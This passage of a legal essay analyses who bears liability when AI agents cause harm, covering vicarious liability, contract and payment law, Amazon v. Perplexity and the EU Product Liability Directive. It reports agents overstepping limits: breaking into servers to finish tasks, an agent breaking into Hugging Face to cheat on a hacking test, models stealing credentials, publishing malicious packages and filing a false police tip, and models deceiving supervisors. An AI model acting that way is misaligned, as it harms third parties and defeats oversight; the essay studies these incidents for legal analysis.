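Monitoring is the most contested part of the argument. B can read its logs and stop a session, which D can't do, but B doesn't know why C's model does what it does. Gabison and Xian describe models that deceive their supervisors or tell them what they want to hear, which makes supervision less reliable. An employer can usually ask an employee for an explanation and judge whether it sounds true. B can ask the agent, but the answer may be no more reliable than the order. C may also update the model, and B may not notice the change until something goes wrong.

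This is a good objection to calling B careless. It is weaker against vicarious liability, which never required employers to know what their employees were thinking. B also doesn't need to understand a model to cap its spending at $500 or require approval for orders of more than ten of any item. Those limits would have stopped the order for 40 chairs, whatever caused it. The objection becomes much stronger when the harm comes from something B could not have limited without making the agent useless, such as a false statement in an otherwise normal email.

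The argument from profit is that a business that earns money from an agent should bear the losses the agent causes, instead of leaving them with strangers. But B's fee on a chair order may be a dollar or two, and the loss could be thousands. C also profits, and so does Ana, who saves an evening of shopping. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, identifies "benefit externalization" as one of the few features of AI that may need special treatment. A deployer that pays for all the harm but captures only part of the benefit may not deploy an agent that would do more good than harm. A hospital's diagnostic agent might be an example. A shopping agent is a weaker example, since B can charge its customers for most of what they gain.

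Finally, B can insure, and it can spread the cost of one bad order over all its customers, while a small shop might struggle to absorb it. Insurance is harder to rely on when thousands of deployers use the same model, because a single fault can produce claims against all of them in the same week. Some insurers are already cautious, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A deployer that can't buy cover is still easier to sue than software, but it may not be able to pay.

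A careless driver can lose his job, and the victim can sue him personally, so he has his own reasons to take care even when his employer is liable. Neither threat deters a software agent. Only the people and companies around it can be pressured to prevent harm, so the case for holding at least one of them responsible is stronger than it is with a human employee. This doesn't prove that B should always be the one. The case for B is strongest when B is a business that controls the settings and keeps the logs, and weak when B has bought a finished product whose settings the seller has fixed.

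### Means that nobody ordered

Alice's assistant broke into the cloud provider's servers to continue the task she had given it. Courts have long dealt with similar cases involving human employees.

In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Co.* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and overturned a rival bus. The company was liable because he had been doing its work, even though he did it in a way it had forbidden. A deployer that tells its agent never to break into anything would be in a similar position. Otherwise, B could escape liability by adding one sentence to the agent's instructions.

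Employers are usually not liable when an employee acts from personal motives. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. He had a grudge against the company and was trying to harm it.

An AI agent has no personal motives, so it is hard to say what an "independent course of conduct" would be for one. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to define it. Under the law of "frolic and detour", an employer remains liable for an employee's minor detour but not for a frolic, in which the employee abandons the job for his own purposes. Yao treats an agent that replaces its assigned goal as being on a "computational frolic" and calls this autonomous drift. In Yao's account, liability then moves from the user to the developer, who is strictly liable under product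 liability law for building an agent that could drift without checking back.

To separate drift from a bad choice of means, Yao would have a court put four questions to the agent's log:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible or legally significant act, without asking for confirmation?

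In Alice's case, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. The break-in was unauthorised but connected to her goal, so it isn't drift in Yao's sense. Yao would compare Alice to someone who hires an independent contractor. She chose the result and the agent chose the method, so liability should normally fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent act without adequate limits.

Yao reaches a similar conclusion about a real incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. For Yao, the main issue is whether the agent's interface gave him a real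 chance to check the commitment before the agent made it. The organisers would presumably have pointed to apparent authority and asked what Heyneman had done to make the agent look entitled to negotiate.

A clearer example of drift would be a shopping agent that started mining cryptocurrency on D's servers, since no chain of steps connects that to buying chairs. Here the frolic rule works badly as a defence for deployers, because it frees B from liability in the cases that are most alarming and hardest for a victim to anticipate. Yao would make the developer pay, but American product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a business that lost only money might be unable to recover from either B or C. In California, B's argument would also come close to the autonomy defence that AB 316 bars.

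Another American case is a better test of scope. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returned at night to his Coast Guard ship in a Brooklyn dry dock and turned wheels that controlled the dock's valves. The dock flooded and the ship partly sank. He was not trying to help the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. It would not have held the government liable if he had burned down the bar where he had been drinking.

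Applied to agents, the test is whether the harm is typical of what can go wrong when a business runs an agent of that kind. Breaking through a barrier to finish a task now looks typical. Farrar recounts that OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Some cases will be uncertain, because behaviour that seems bizarre one year may be a familiar risk the next. Even so, the test is more useful to a deployer deciding whether to run an agent than trying to establish the software's purpose.

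Gabison and Xian say little about the problem of scope. They assume that the principal has enough control for vicarious liability and concentrate on why supervision fails. They also present a case for making AI providers strictly liable, since users may be unable to find or fix a defect. They would let providers and users divide the cost by contract. Such a contract could settle how much B and C each pay, but it couldn't bind D or the cloud provider.

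Herbosch is more sceptical of special rules, arguing that AI agents mostly raise problems already familiar in tort law. Uncertainty about whether an agent caused a loss, for instance, resembles uncertainty about whether a doctor's treatment caused a patient's injury. Herbosch prefers "targeted refinements" to a new system. A presumption about who deployed an agent could qualify as one, because it leaves the rest of tort law unchanged. Yao's drift rule is a bigger change, since it uses the agent's conduct to decide which defendant faces strict liability.

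### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have so far held deployers liable without calling the software an employee. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

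British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case in February 2024. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The tribunal found Air Canada itself liable for negligent misrepresentation. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so it did not need the rules on employees or scope of employment. That approach is simple and works well when a business speaks to its own customers through its own site. It would be less helpful against an agent that deals with strangers on other people's websites, where the claimant might not know whose agent it was. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small.

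### Google's AI summaries in Munich and Berlin

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), went further on 28 May 2026. A Google search for a publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" had produced an AI summary that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and frequent name changes. None of the pages it cited made that connection. The publisher and a related company complained to Google in February and then sought an injunction.

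The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, not a list of search results. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Users' ability to check the links didn't excuse a false summary. The judges were also concerned that the publishers might have no protection if Google wasn't responsible, because they couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the false claims.

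This case strongly supports attributing an AI system's output to the company that offers it, but it is a limited precedent for deployers. Google both developed and deployed its system, whereas B uses C's model and could say that it doesn't control the algorithms. The case also concerned an interim order to stop repeating the statements, for which German law doesn't require fault, and the court did not have to decide damages.

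Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the judges saw AI summaries as information from other websites, for which the search engine only provided the technical framework, and declined to treat the summaries as the operator's own commercial communication. The courts may have differed partly because of the type of claim. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it would appeal the Munich ruling, so German law on this point is not settled.

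### Principles and regulators

The closest thing to a general rule for deployers comes from the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) attributes an automated decision to the "operator", the person who both controls the system's risks and benefits from running it in a business or profession. If a company's recruitment program picks a candidate and sends a job offer, the offer is the company's, even if someone else wrote the software or supplied the data.

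The operator can still prove that a system failure, bad data or outside interference caused the decision despite the operator's due care, but it bears the burden of proof. Proving this doesn't undo the attribution, but it may let the operator cancel the decision as an excusable mistake or avoid liability. A separate principle allocates the risk of harm to the operator, though "not necessarily solely".

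Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell also draws on a 2019 report by an EU expert group, which proposed a true presumption. If a system had failed to log information that a victim needed, or the victim couldn't get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the missing fact in the victim's favour. An operator that had to pay for this reason could recover the money from a producer that had left out the logging tools. This is a sensible answer to B's complaint that it can't see inside C's product, because D gets paid and the dispute over the logs is left to B and C.

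These principles are not law, and they cover only business use. B would be an operator, but Ana wouldn't be one if she ran the agent herself to furnish her kitchen.

Singapore has relied on guidance. IMDA's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, starts from the position that humans remain ultimately accountable. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can access and to decide in advance which actions need human approval. The lawyers whom IMDA convened that spring identified similar controls and assigned most of them to the business that sets up the agent. This assignment is a good reason to ask the business for an explanation first, but neither the framework nor the lawyers' work requires a court to presume the business liable.

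Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Speaking about AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to language that makes AI tools sound like people. He argued that when a tool carries out an instruction, people don't treat the tool as the problem. According to Brinsa, he also said that when companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions.

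PocketOS complicates that account because its agent broke the company's written rules. The agent used access that the company had left available to it, so the company's responsibility depends more on the agent's permissions than on its instructions. Ferguson's remarks also described one official's enforcement policy, not a legal rule. In 2024 he had dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He thought a provider should not be liable merely because customers might misuse its product. His position is therefore stricter toward companies that direct an agent than toward those that supply one.

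The FTC has since begun an industry-wide inquiry into AI laboratories, which was under way by the end of September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan notes that the reported subjects include safety controls for agents and incidents in which agents left their test environments. In those incidents the laboratories were running their own models, so we may learn little from the inquiry about a deployer that buys its model from someone else.

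### Orders and break-ins

Employers' liability fits Alice's case better than it fits the chairs. The cloud provider's claim doesn't depend on a contract, and the break-in would clearly be a wrong if a human had done it. A presumption that the assistant was the company's and was acting within its task would give the provider a defendant. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that the assistant wasn't its own. To show that the break-in was outside the task, the company should have to prove more than that nobody ordered the break-in.

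D's claim is mainly about a contract. Ordering too many chairs isn't a tort, so vicarious liability doesn't make B pay for them. D would have to show that B was the buyer, or that B had made its agent appear entitled to buy on B's account. If B had always presented itself as a service acting for its customers, D probably thought it was selling to Ana. But if the agent told D that Ana had confirmed the number, that would be a false statement made in the course of B's business, much like the chatbot's answer to Moffatt, and D could reasonably ask B to pay for shipping 36 chairs both ways.

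## Presuming the user

American contract law already points D toward Ana, because it treats a program that places orders as the tool of the person who uses it. The rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Section 14 of the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Ana therefore can't escape the order for 40 chairs just by showing that she never saw it.

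Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove in any manner. The drafters explain in their comments that a person's acts include those of her electronic tools. In one of their examples, a business programs its computer to reorder goods when stock runs low, and the purchase order the computer issues in the business's name is attributable to the business.

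That business both programmed the computer and used it. In the chair example, B programmed the agent and Ana used it, and the Act doesn't specify which matters more. If the order named Ana as the buyer, a court would probably treat it as hers. If it named only B, D would have a harder time attributing it to her.

Under Section 9, D still has to prove whose act the order was, so the section doesn't create a presumption. The comments come close to creating one, because once D shows that the electronic signature on the order is Ana's, they treat the order as hers too unless she establishes fraud, forgery or another ground for invalidating it.

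The Act helps Ana less with mistakes. Its drafters imagined a buyer who orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's own computer system changes the number to 1,000. The outcome depends on the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract, unless the seller skipped an agreed check that would have caught the change.

People get more protection from their own mistakes than from their agents' mistakes. Suppose Ana had used D's automated checkout herself and typed 40 when she meant 4. If the checkout gave her no chance to correct the number, she could cancel, provided that she told D promptly, followed reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and hadn't benefited from them. D's terms could not take this right away. But the comments limit it to human errors, so it doesn't cover a number that her agent got wrong, even though she couldn't check the agent's software. The drafters probably imagined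 that buyers with electronic agents would be businesses, for which this result makes more sense.

B's terms of service could weaken Ana's claim against B for the cost of the mistake. A legislature that holds Ana to the order because she has that claim should stop B from using its terms to remove it.

### The European Law Institute's rules for consumers

Article 22 of the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (2025) also attributes a digital assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, within limits. The rules are a proposal for legislators and cover both how businesses should design and supply digital assistants and the contracts that the assistants make.

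Article 6 offers two ways to keep the consumer involved before she is bound. Under the confirmation model, the assistant needs her approval before it concludes a contract, while under the objection model it can go ahead unless she objects. In Ana's case, a confirmation screen showing "40 chairs, $2,000" would probably have prevented the dispute. The objection model would have protected her only if she noticed the message in time, and she might have been using an agent so that she didn't have to watch for messages.

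These safeguards make attribution to the consumer much easier to defend. If Ana approved 40 chairs on a clear screen, it is hardly unfair to treat the order as hers. If B's agent skipped that step, B has broken a design rule, and Ana can complain against B without proving that its model was careless.

The institute had earlier proposed attributing automated decisions to the business that operates the system. The two proposals are compatible when a business uses its own program to make offers to customers. They are harder to combine when a consumer like Ana uses a program run by a business like B, because B looks like an operator and Ana looks like the user of a digital assistant.

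### A draft for businesses

Businesses could settle more of this by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, who wrote the earlier principles, and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* with UNCITRAL. Two trading partners, or the users of an online marketplace, could adopt these clauses. The text, dated 28 May 2026, is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

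The draft lets the parties decide what counts as an "unexpected outcome" and limit attribution when one occurs. It has three alternative definitions of the term. Under article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, by contrast, surprise alone is no reason to deny attribution, although an agreed procedure takes priority. Suppose a hotel's contract with D lets the hotel's agent order up to 50 chairs at a time. The manager asks for 4, but the agent orders 40.

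| Definition | Is the order unexpected? |
|---|---|
| The action falls outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract | No, because the contract allows 50 |
| The parties could not reasonably have expected the action | Probably not, if the hotel often buys dozens of chairs |
| The action departs from parameters or objectives that the user set | Probably yes, because the manager asked for 4 |

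D should be wary of the last definition. D can read the contract and look up the hotel's past orders, but it can't see what the manager typed. Only the hotel would have evidence of its own mistake, and it would have a reason to exaggerate that mistake if the chairs turned out to be ugly. The first definition is the easiest to apply, and it gives the hotel a reason to negotiate a lower limit.

The draft also lets the parties list which systems they may use. In one version, a business that uses an unlisted system must accept the legal effects of what the system does, compensate the other side for losses, and possibly give up the right to call an outcome unexpected. This penalty is sensible, since D might have priced its goods assuming the hotel was using a system both had tested. But it would be harsh on a consumer, who would rarely negotiate such a list. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and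 Twigg-Flesner accept that their terms would need changes for consumer contracts, where European law restricts unfair terms.

### Banks start from the opposite end

Payment law protects the account holder more. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. If a thief uses Ana's card, she generally loses no more than $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing. A late report can cost her up to $500, and she can lose more if she leaves a fraudulent payment on her statement unreported for over 60 days. The bank bears the rest of the loss. If Ana denies authorising a payment, the statute behind the regulation makes the bank prove that she authorised it.

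The EU's second Payment Services Directive has a similar rule. Under article 72, when a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. A record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented. If a card is stolen, the customer normally bears at most €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

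The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on in November 2025. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the rule that a record of use may not be enough.

Banks can operate under these rules because they choose the security system and can spread the cost of fraud across all their customers. The same is true of B. A legislature that copied payment law would therefore require B to prove that Ana had asked for the 40 chairs. A log entry showing only that her account was open would not be enough.

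### Did Ana authorise 40 chairs?

Payment law protects Ana well against theft, but an agent misreading an instruction isn't theft. She gave the agent the task, and she gave B her card so that the agent could pay.

Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. It excludes transfers by anyone she gave her card or login to, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a relative or co-worker who does more than the consumer allowed, and makes her fully liable to the bank for those transfers.

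If B counts as the person to whom Ana gave her card, she is in the same position as someone who lent her brother a card for groceries and he bought a television. For the bank's purposes, the payment for all 40 chairs is then authorised. If she runs the agent on her own laptop, her argument is even weaker, since no other person started the payment. Her argument is stronger if a thief broke into her account with B, because she never gave the thief anything.

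A separate American rule for credit cards caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50 and makes the card company prove that the use was authorised. But apparent authority counts as authorisation, and a shop that saw an agent using Ana's name, card and address could say that the agent looked entitled to buy.

In Europe, the answer depends more on what Ana approved. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and European banks often have to ask customers to approve a particular amount to a particular shop. If she approved $2,000 for D in her banking app, the bank isn't responsible for the agent's error. If she only gave the agent general permission to buy chairs, she could argue that she never consented to this payment.

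The directive has another rule that might suit agents better. When a shop or other recipient initiates a payment and the customer's authorisation didn't specify the exact amount, she can sometimes get a refund if it was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances. She has eight weeks to ask. The rule was made for payments such as direct debits and hotel charges, and it applies even though the customer authorised the payment. If it were applied to an agent with an open-ended permission, Ana could recover a surprising charge without treating it as if a stranger had made it. She would still need to settle with D, which could sue for the price if the contract was valid.

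So the order for 40 chairs could count as Ana's under contract law, and the payment could count as authorised under American banking rules, even though everyone believes she wanted 4. Signed purchase mandates could narrow the dispute if they showed what she had approved, but neither the contract nor the payment settles whether B should reimburse her.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user may have permission to do something herself but be unable to give her agent that permission. This issue arises in Amazon's November 2025 suit against Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The assistant logs in to a customer's Amazon account and shops there at her request. Amazon accused Perplexity of hiding when Comet was shopping and of refusing to stop.

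On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have banned the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. Courthouse News quotes her finding of strong evidence that Perplexity enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". She thought this probably broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and California's equivalent law.

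She relied on a 2016 case in which Power, a rival social network, kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that Power needed permission from both the account owners and Facebook. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) compares an agent, on this view, to a friend whom the user sends to the shop. The shop can let the user in and keep the friend out.

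The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and set it aside on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". In their view, the user entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help and Perplexity didn't enter them at all, so the court didn't have to decide whether the user's permission extended to anyone else.

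The result depended on how the assistant worked. Comet ran on the user's own computer. Perplexity received screenshots and could send the assistant instructions, but on the evidence before the court it did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. According to ZwillGen, Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers directed the assistant's movements around the site, so its actions were Perplexity's. The judges left open whether, on different facts, a company's control over an agent could count as entry. They also said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort.

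That reservation matters for B, whose agent runs on B's servers. Wu points out that agents are increasingly moving to their providers' computers, and it would be strange if Ana's legal position changed because B moved a program from her laptop to a data centre.

Wu proposes replacing this test with a rebuttable presumption that an agent carrying out its user's task has her permission to enter a site. The site could rebut this by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own purposes, such as collecting data for one of its products. The site can examine the requests that reach its servers, but it would need the provider's records to find out what the user had asked for.

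This test works well for permission because it depends on what the agent was doing there, but it would be a poor general test of who is liable. Alice's assistant was also on an errand for her when it broke into the cloud provider's servers. Wu's presumption would not help the company behind the assistant, because Alice had no right to break in and so had no permission to pass on. But if a court also treated the errand as decisive for liability, Alice would be held responsible for a crime she neither wanted nor expected.

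The Ninth Circuit worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could make users criminals for asking an agent to shop. But the court's own reading treats the user as the one who enters the site, which exposes users to a different risk. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. The judges noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service with users.

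Amazon can close the accounts of customers who break those terms by using agents. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using Comet, although it had spent heavily on suing Perplexity. That is understandable, since one suit against Perplexity could stop every copy of the assistant, while suing customers one at a time would be expensive and bad for business. A rule that presumes only the user responsible can leave a claimant with thousands of defendants it does not want to sue.

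On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon is now relying on contract law more than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling rested on evidence about how Comet works, so new evidence could still change the outcome.

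Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use those details without seeing them. Whichever company is right, a shopper who reads the message learns that she may have broken a contract because of how Meta built its product.

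### What the user chose

The best argument for presuming the user responsible is that she started the purchase. Ana wanted chairs, chose an agent to buy them and would have kept them if the agent had got the number right. Her address was on the order, and D had good reason to think it was selling to her. If sellers had to check the instructions behind each order before shipping, buying through agents would be slow and expensive for everyone.

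Without this default, users could also speculate at the shop's expense. Someone could tell an agent to buy concert tickets, then keep them if the resale price rose or claim that the agent had misunderstood if the price fell. The claim would be hard for the shop to disprove, because only the user and B know what she typed. Holding users to their agents' orders removes most of the temptation.

The argument is weaker when the agent makes a mistake that the user couldn't have prevented. Ana can choose her words carefully and set a spending limit if B offers one, but she can't inspect the model, test it on a thousand orders or find out how often it confuses 4 with 40. B can do some of this and C can do more. Even a careful user may not learn about the problem until the lorry arrives.

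Ana also can't spread the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that one order in 1,000 goes wrong and each mistake costs $1,800, the price of 36 chairs at $50 each. B could cover every mistake by adding $1.80 to its fee for each order. If users bear the loss, Ana pays the full $1,800. B can also fix the mistake after seeing it across many customers, whereas Ana sees it only once.

These points support presuming that Ana is the buyer, with a right to recover from B if its agent departed from her instructions, but not that she must pay for everything the agent does to strangers. In Alice's case, the cloud provider never relied on an order from her, she gained nothing from the break-in, and she had told the assistant to ask before taking sensitive steps. The cloud provider also had no chance to check with Alice, whereas D could have asked Ana to confirm a large order.

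### Businesses and hobbyists

A hotel that uses B's agent is in a stronger position than Ana. It can negotiate with B over who pays for errors, require a manager to approve large orders and insure against losses, though it is less likely to have a consumer's right to return goods. The agent's mistakes are closer to an ordinary business cost, like an employee ordering the wrong towels.

Payment law already treats businesses differently from consumers. Regulation E protects only consumers. An American bank can generally hold a business to a wire transfer order, even one sent by a thief, if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The business can avoid liability by proving that the thief didn't get in through its staff or anything else it controlled. EU law lets banks and business customers agree that article 72 won't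 apply to them. A presumption against business users of AI agents could follow the American model. The hotel would then be liable for orders that pass an agreed check unless it proves that the intrusion came from outside.

The hobbyist who installs an open-source agent at home is harder to classify. He is both deployer and user, so a presumption against either applies to him. He pays no fee to a firm B and has no service contract that would let him recover his losses. He chose the permissions and can read the agent's code, even if he can't understand the model behind it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also fits him closely, since the program runs on his own computer and no one else needs to be involved.

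That makes him the obvious person to presume responsible for what his agent buys. He could have given it a prepaid card with $200 on it, which would have prevented a $2,000 order. But he has no customers to spread a loss across, and he may have followed an installation guide without understanding that it gave the agent access to his files and passwords. He should still usually have to pay for the chairs. If the agent causes a large loss to a stranger, a presumption gives the victim someone to sue, but the user may not have the money to pay.

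## Presuming the developer

If the user cannot pay and the deployer is hard to find, the victim will seek compensation from the company that trained the model. In the best-documented break-ins by AI agents so far, that company was also running the agents.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model the attacker had used, or whether it was a commercial service or an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines.

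OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on the company's network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had broken into Hugging Face to find the solutions to an internal test of hacking ability they were taking.

OpenAI published its full findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. One OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that was, and the tests resumed. Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face's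 chief executive had asked OpenAI for remedies that included $100 million in computing resources, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

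The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In another of the three incidents, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose login details the model stole and used. An investigator at that company would have traced the package to an account registered with a free email address.

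Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and in August found a fourth incident. It had happened in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

On 9 October Anthropic reported less serious behaviour, some of it on US government websites. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this behaviour into four kinds, one of which was submitting a sensitive form on a real site. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*,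 2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

### What a presumption would have changed

A presumption against developers would not have given Hugging Face anyone to sue on 16 July. To rely on it, Hugging Face would probably have had to prove that a particular developer's model had acted, and it couldn't prove that about any model. By 21 July OpenAI had admitted that its model had acted, so a court would have had nothing left to presume. The same is true of the organisations that learned about their break-ins from Anthropic.

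The presumption would matter if a victim could prove which model had acted but not who was running it. Most use of a popular commercial model is by customers, so a court that presumed the developer was running it would usually be wrong. Suppose 1 disputed action in 100 came from a developer's own tests, and victims could prove 30% of those cases. By the earlier formula, the presumption would reduce mistakes only if more than 99% of innocent developers could prove they were not running the model.

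A developer that hosts its own model might rebut the presumption by finding the session in its records and naming the customer. The presumption would then mainly make developers identify deployers. A legislature could impose that duty directly, as Britain does by requiring car owners to identify drivers.

Attribution also would not establish what anybody knew. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. Even if the tip counts as Anthropic's, there is no sign that anyone there knew about it when the model sent it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins raised the same doubt about OpenAI, since hacking laws have a similar requirement.

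A duty to report would have helped these victims more. California's law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The notice also goes to the state rather than the victim. If OpenAI and Anthropic had not chosen to disclose what they had found, the victims might never have known whom to ask.

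### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will soon make it easier to sue software companies. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

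Suppose B's agent is tidying Ana's laptop and deletes ten years of family photographs. If she sues B in an EU country, the case could go like this:

1. Ana presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. Under article 9, the court can order B to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and test results, while protecting its trade secrets.
3. If B doesn't comply, article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume this if Ana proves an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
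4. If Ana shows that the agent was defective and that the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
5. If the technology still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever she couldn't prove.
6. B can rebut any of these presumptions.

Ana must still show that B's agent deleted the photographs. If a virus or her son might have deleted them, article 10 doesn't let the court presume that the agent did. The presumptions concern a product's defect and what the defect caused. They don't establish who acted, and they would not turn Ana's order for 40 chairs into B's.

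The directive does help Ana find a defendant. If she can't identify the manufacturer or another responsible business in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. If the distributor does neither within a month, it becomes liable.

"Manufacturer" also covers more than the company that trained the model. B is a manufacturer because it makes the agent. C may be liable too if its model was a defective component, and Ana could then claim the full amount from either. The directive therefore doesn't settle whether B or C should be held responsible first, but Ana doesn't have to choose correctly between them.

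Many typical losses from agents fall outside it:

| Loss | Can the injured party claim? |
|---|---|
| An agent mismanages a heater and burns Ana's kitchen | Yes |
| An agent deletes her photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them for free |
| Ana pays for 36 chairs she didn't want | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A break-in exposes a stranger's private letters | No, if the loss of privacy is the only harm |
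| A cloud provider has to rebuild its servers | No, because only people can claim, not companies |

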